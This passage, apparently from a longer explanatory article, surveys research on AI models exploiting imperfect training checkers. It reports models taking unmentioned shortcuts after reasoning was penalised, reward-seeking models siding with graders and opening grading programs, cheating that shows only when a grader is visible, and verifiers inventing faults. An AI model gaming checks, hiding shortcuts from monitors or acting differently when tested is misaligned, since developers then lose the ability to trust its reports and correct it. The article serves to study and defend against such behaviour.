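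An experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows that even a checker with no false acceptances can reinforce a bad habit. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing. The answer key was always accurate, but a correct answer earned the same reward whether the model had worked it out or copied it.

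### Google's training incident

A checker may also score a model's written reasoning, where the model sometimes mentions that it is taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

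Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words related to such shortcuts appeared, while features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the ones the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. That is good evidence that the penalty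 caused the change, although it comes from a single comparison.

Models can also learn to take shortcuts often without mentioning them, even when training doesn't penalize their reasoning. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions where a cue in the prompt pointed to a wrong answer that would earn a high reward. After ordinary training, 88% of responses exploited the cue without admitting it. When they first taught the model to acknowledge the influence of cues, the figure was 6%. Teaching this doesn't stop a model from exploiting a faulty checker, but it makes the exploitation much easier for a person to see and the checker easier to repair.

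### Models that side with their grader

A model can earn a high reward by doing what its developer wants or by working out what the grader (the checker that assigns the reward) will accept. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

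The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing the task. The two authorities had to disagree because, in early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted tended to assume that the others wanted it too.

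Højmark and colleagues did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that had included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The change of documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and by about 2 in the early one.

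The trend also appeared in harmless coding-style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders, but its choices between authorities other than the grader changed much less. In a separate test with the open model gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

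Other models trained against a checker may not develop this tendency. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training, but did not find the effect. The study was a course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in amount and kind.

β is much harder to predict when the generator does try to satisfy its checker. In the example with hidden errors, the generator had to produce a hidden error by chance before training could reinforce it, but a generator that reasons about its checker can search for one. In some of Højmark and colleagues' tests, the o3 versions looked for the grading program and opened it in up to a third of attempts.

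The behaviour may also depend on whether a grader seems to be present. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most faulty tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did such things only when the researchers told it in a prompt that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, so a test without a visible grader would have missed the problem.

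### Whether several checkers are harder to exploit

Suppose the developer in the example adds a second checker, and either checker can veto an answer. The new checker always rejects 18 of the 20 hidden errors and always accepts the other two. After ten rounds of training, 2.0% of answers are wrong, compared with 6.7% with one checker. After 30 rounds, 58% are wrong, compared with 37% with one checker.

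The reversal comes from false rejections. If each checker independently rejects a tenth of the right answers, only 81% of right answers pass both, so the errors that both checkers miss have a bigger advantage over right answers than they would with one checker. If both checkers reject the same right answers, 90% of right answers still pass, and only 5.6% of answers are wrong after 30 rounds. Adding checkers leaves fewer errors for training to reinforce, but it can make training reinforce the remaining errors faster.

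In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used the same data to train several reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. They used a larger model in place of human judgement. They rewarded the generator according to the lowest score in the group, or reduced its reward when the reward models disagreed. Both methods made the generator much less likely to earn high scores for answers that the larger model rated poorly. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the problem in their tests.

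Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* They found that groups were harder to exploit when their members had been trained separately from the start, not just fine-tuned separately. But even the members of those groups shared some errors. For example, they all overrated answers written as lists, so the generator learned to write lists. Shared errors also limit panels that vote, but training pushes the generator towards those errors.

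How a developer combines the scores also matters. Redwood Research gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, so a program can make up for a failed test with a higher score from the reward model. Taking the lowest score, or giving each checker a veto, prevents this but again increases false rejections.

Another concern is that variety in training may itself encourage a model to think about its graders. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

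Suppose a developer can train a model on 10,000 practice attempts. If the developer splits them evenly among ten kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn the skills each one needs. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only ten attempts at each. A habit of working out what the grader rewards gets practice on all 10,000 attempts in both cases, so it has a bigger advantage over task-specific skills when the tasks are more varied.

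*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy model. The rarer the habit of thinking about the grader is initially, the more varied the training must be before the habit takes over, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. The result assumes that thinking about the grader helps the model score well and carries over between tasks better than ordinary skills do. Varied training should also favour honest skills that carry over well, such as careful arithmetic.

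If the prediction is right, it complicates the standard advice to use many different checkers, because a model that has learned to work out what each checker accepts may pass them all. Variety should still remove a trick that fools one test suite, since the trick will fail against others. None of these 2026 studies was designed to compare one checker with several. Repeating the o3 experiment on models trained against different numbers of graders would be useful.

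### Training the checkers as well

When a generator learns to exploit a fixed checker, a developer can train the checker to catch the new errors. OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), was an early example. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and documented them, and a model learned to write reviews that found them. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's reviews to those of human reviewers 63% of the time.

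The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. A critic rewarded for convincing people has the same problem as any other generator, because a persuasive false report can score as well as a true one.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to solve this problem for mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues describe a verifier that reads a proof in ordinary language, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier first learned to match scores from human experts. But it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing faults to justify it.

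The researchers therefore trained a second verifier to judge whether the faults listed in the first one's reports exist and whether they justify the score. Its verdict became part of the first verifier's reward. The average quality of the reports, as rated by the second verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the first verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the second, some of the gain could come from reports that the second wrongly accepts, and only an outside check could show how much.

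With both verifiers in place, the system could mark new proofs without people. It examined each proof several times, used the second verifier to confirm any reported faults, and added the results to the first verifier's training data. This replaced human marking completely in the last two rounds of training. The generator also had to assess its own proofs, and part of its reward depended on whether its assessment agreed with the verifier's. It could therefore get a higher reward for admitting a fault than for claiming that a faulty proof was complete.

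Adding a second verifier to check the first leaves the same problem, because the second may also be wrong. DeepSeek's two verifiers started from the same underlying model, and a single model eventually learned both jobs, so they probably share many errors. For proofs, a formal checker such as Lean can supply a reward that doesn't depend on another model's judgement. Essays and research reports have no equivalent checker, so people have to do the final check.

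A newer toy experiment shows what can happen when nothing outside the model checks its ratings. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small Qwen model answer questions, mostly about itself, and rate each answer from 0 to 9, then used the rating as the reward. The 60 training runs produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings, others wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one learned to describe its answer as complete and worth ten out of ten. Answers that received high ratings became more common whatever their quality, even though Zhong did not directly reward the model for giving high ratings.

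*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports similar problems under more controlled conditions. It describes models trained in four environments with deliberate loopholes, one of which involved a model evaluating itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Checkers kept out of training

Measuring the remaining error requires a held-out checker, one that has had no influence on the generator, because the training checker's verdicts can't show how much error is left.

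Google applies this principle to the monitors that read its models' reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the company's safety report, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against these monitors or using their output as a training signal. It does use their findings to repair faulty training environments. This seems a reasonable compromise, since repairing a loophole removes the reward for exploiting it, whereas penalising a model when a monitor flags it rewards shortcuts that the monitor misses.

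Still, every use of a checker's results puts some pressure on the generator. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model that are each wrong 5% of the time, tests each on 500 answers, and releases the one with the fewest measured errors. By luck alone, that version's measured error will typically be a little over 3%. If the checker misses a larger share of some versions' errors, choosing the best score also favours those versions. A developer who uses one held-out set to pick a version should therefore measure its error on another.

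TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security startup Gray Swan's December 2026 test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while models from several other developers had double-digit rates. The low rates suggest that heavy training against automatic checkers doesn't have to produce a model that cheats often. As with other public benchmarks, these rates will become less informative if developers start training models to do well on the same scenarios.

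Keeping a checker out of training is also not enough if it has the same blind spots as the training checkers. A generator that reasons about graders may recognise when it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that chose to follow the user because they thought a grader would reward that choice. Tests should therefore include both tasks that look like ordinary work and tasks that are obviously graded, so that the developer can compare the generator's behaviour on the two.

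A suitable held-out check for the charity's model would be a person who reads the sources behind 50 randomly chosen citations after each round of training. If all 50 support the claims they accompany, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the model's citations don't. The developer can use this result to decide whether to release the model, but should draw a fresh sample for the next version and keep the person's verdicts out of the training data.
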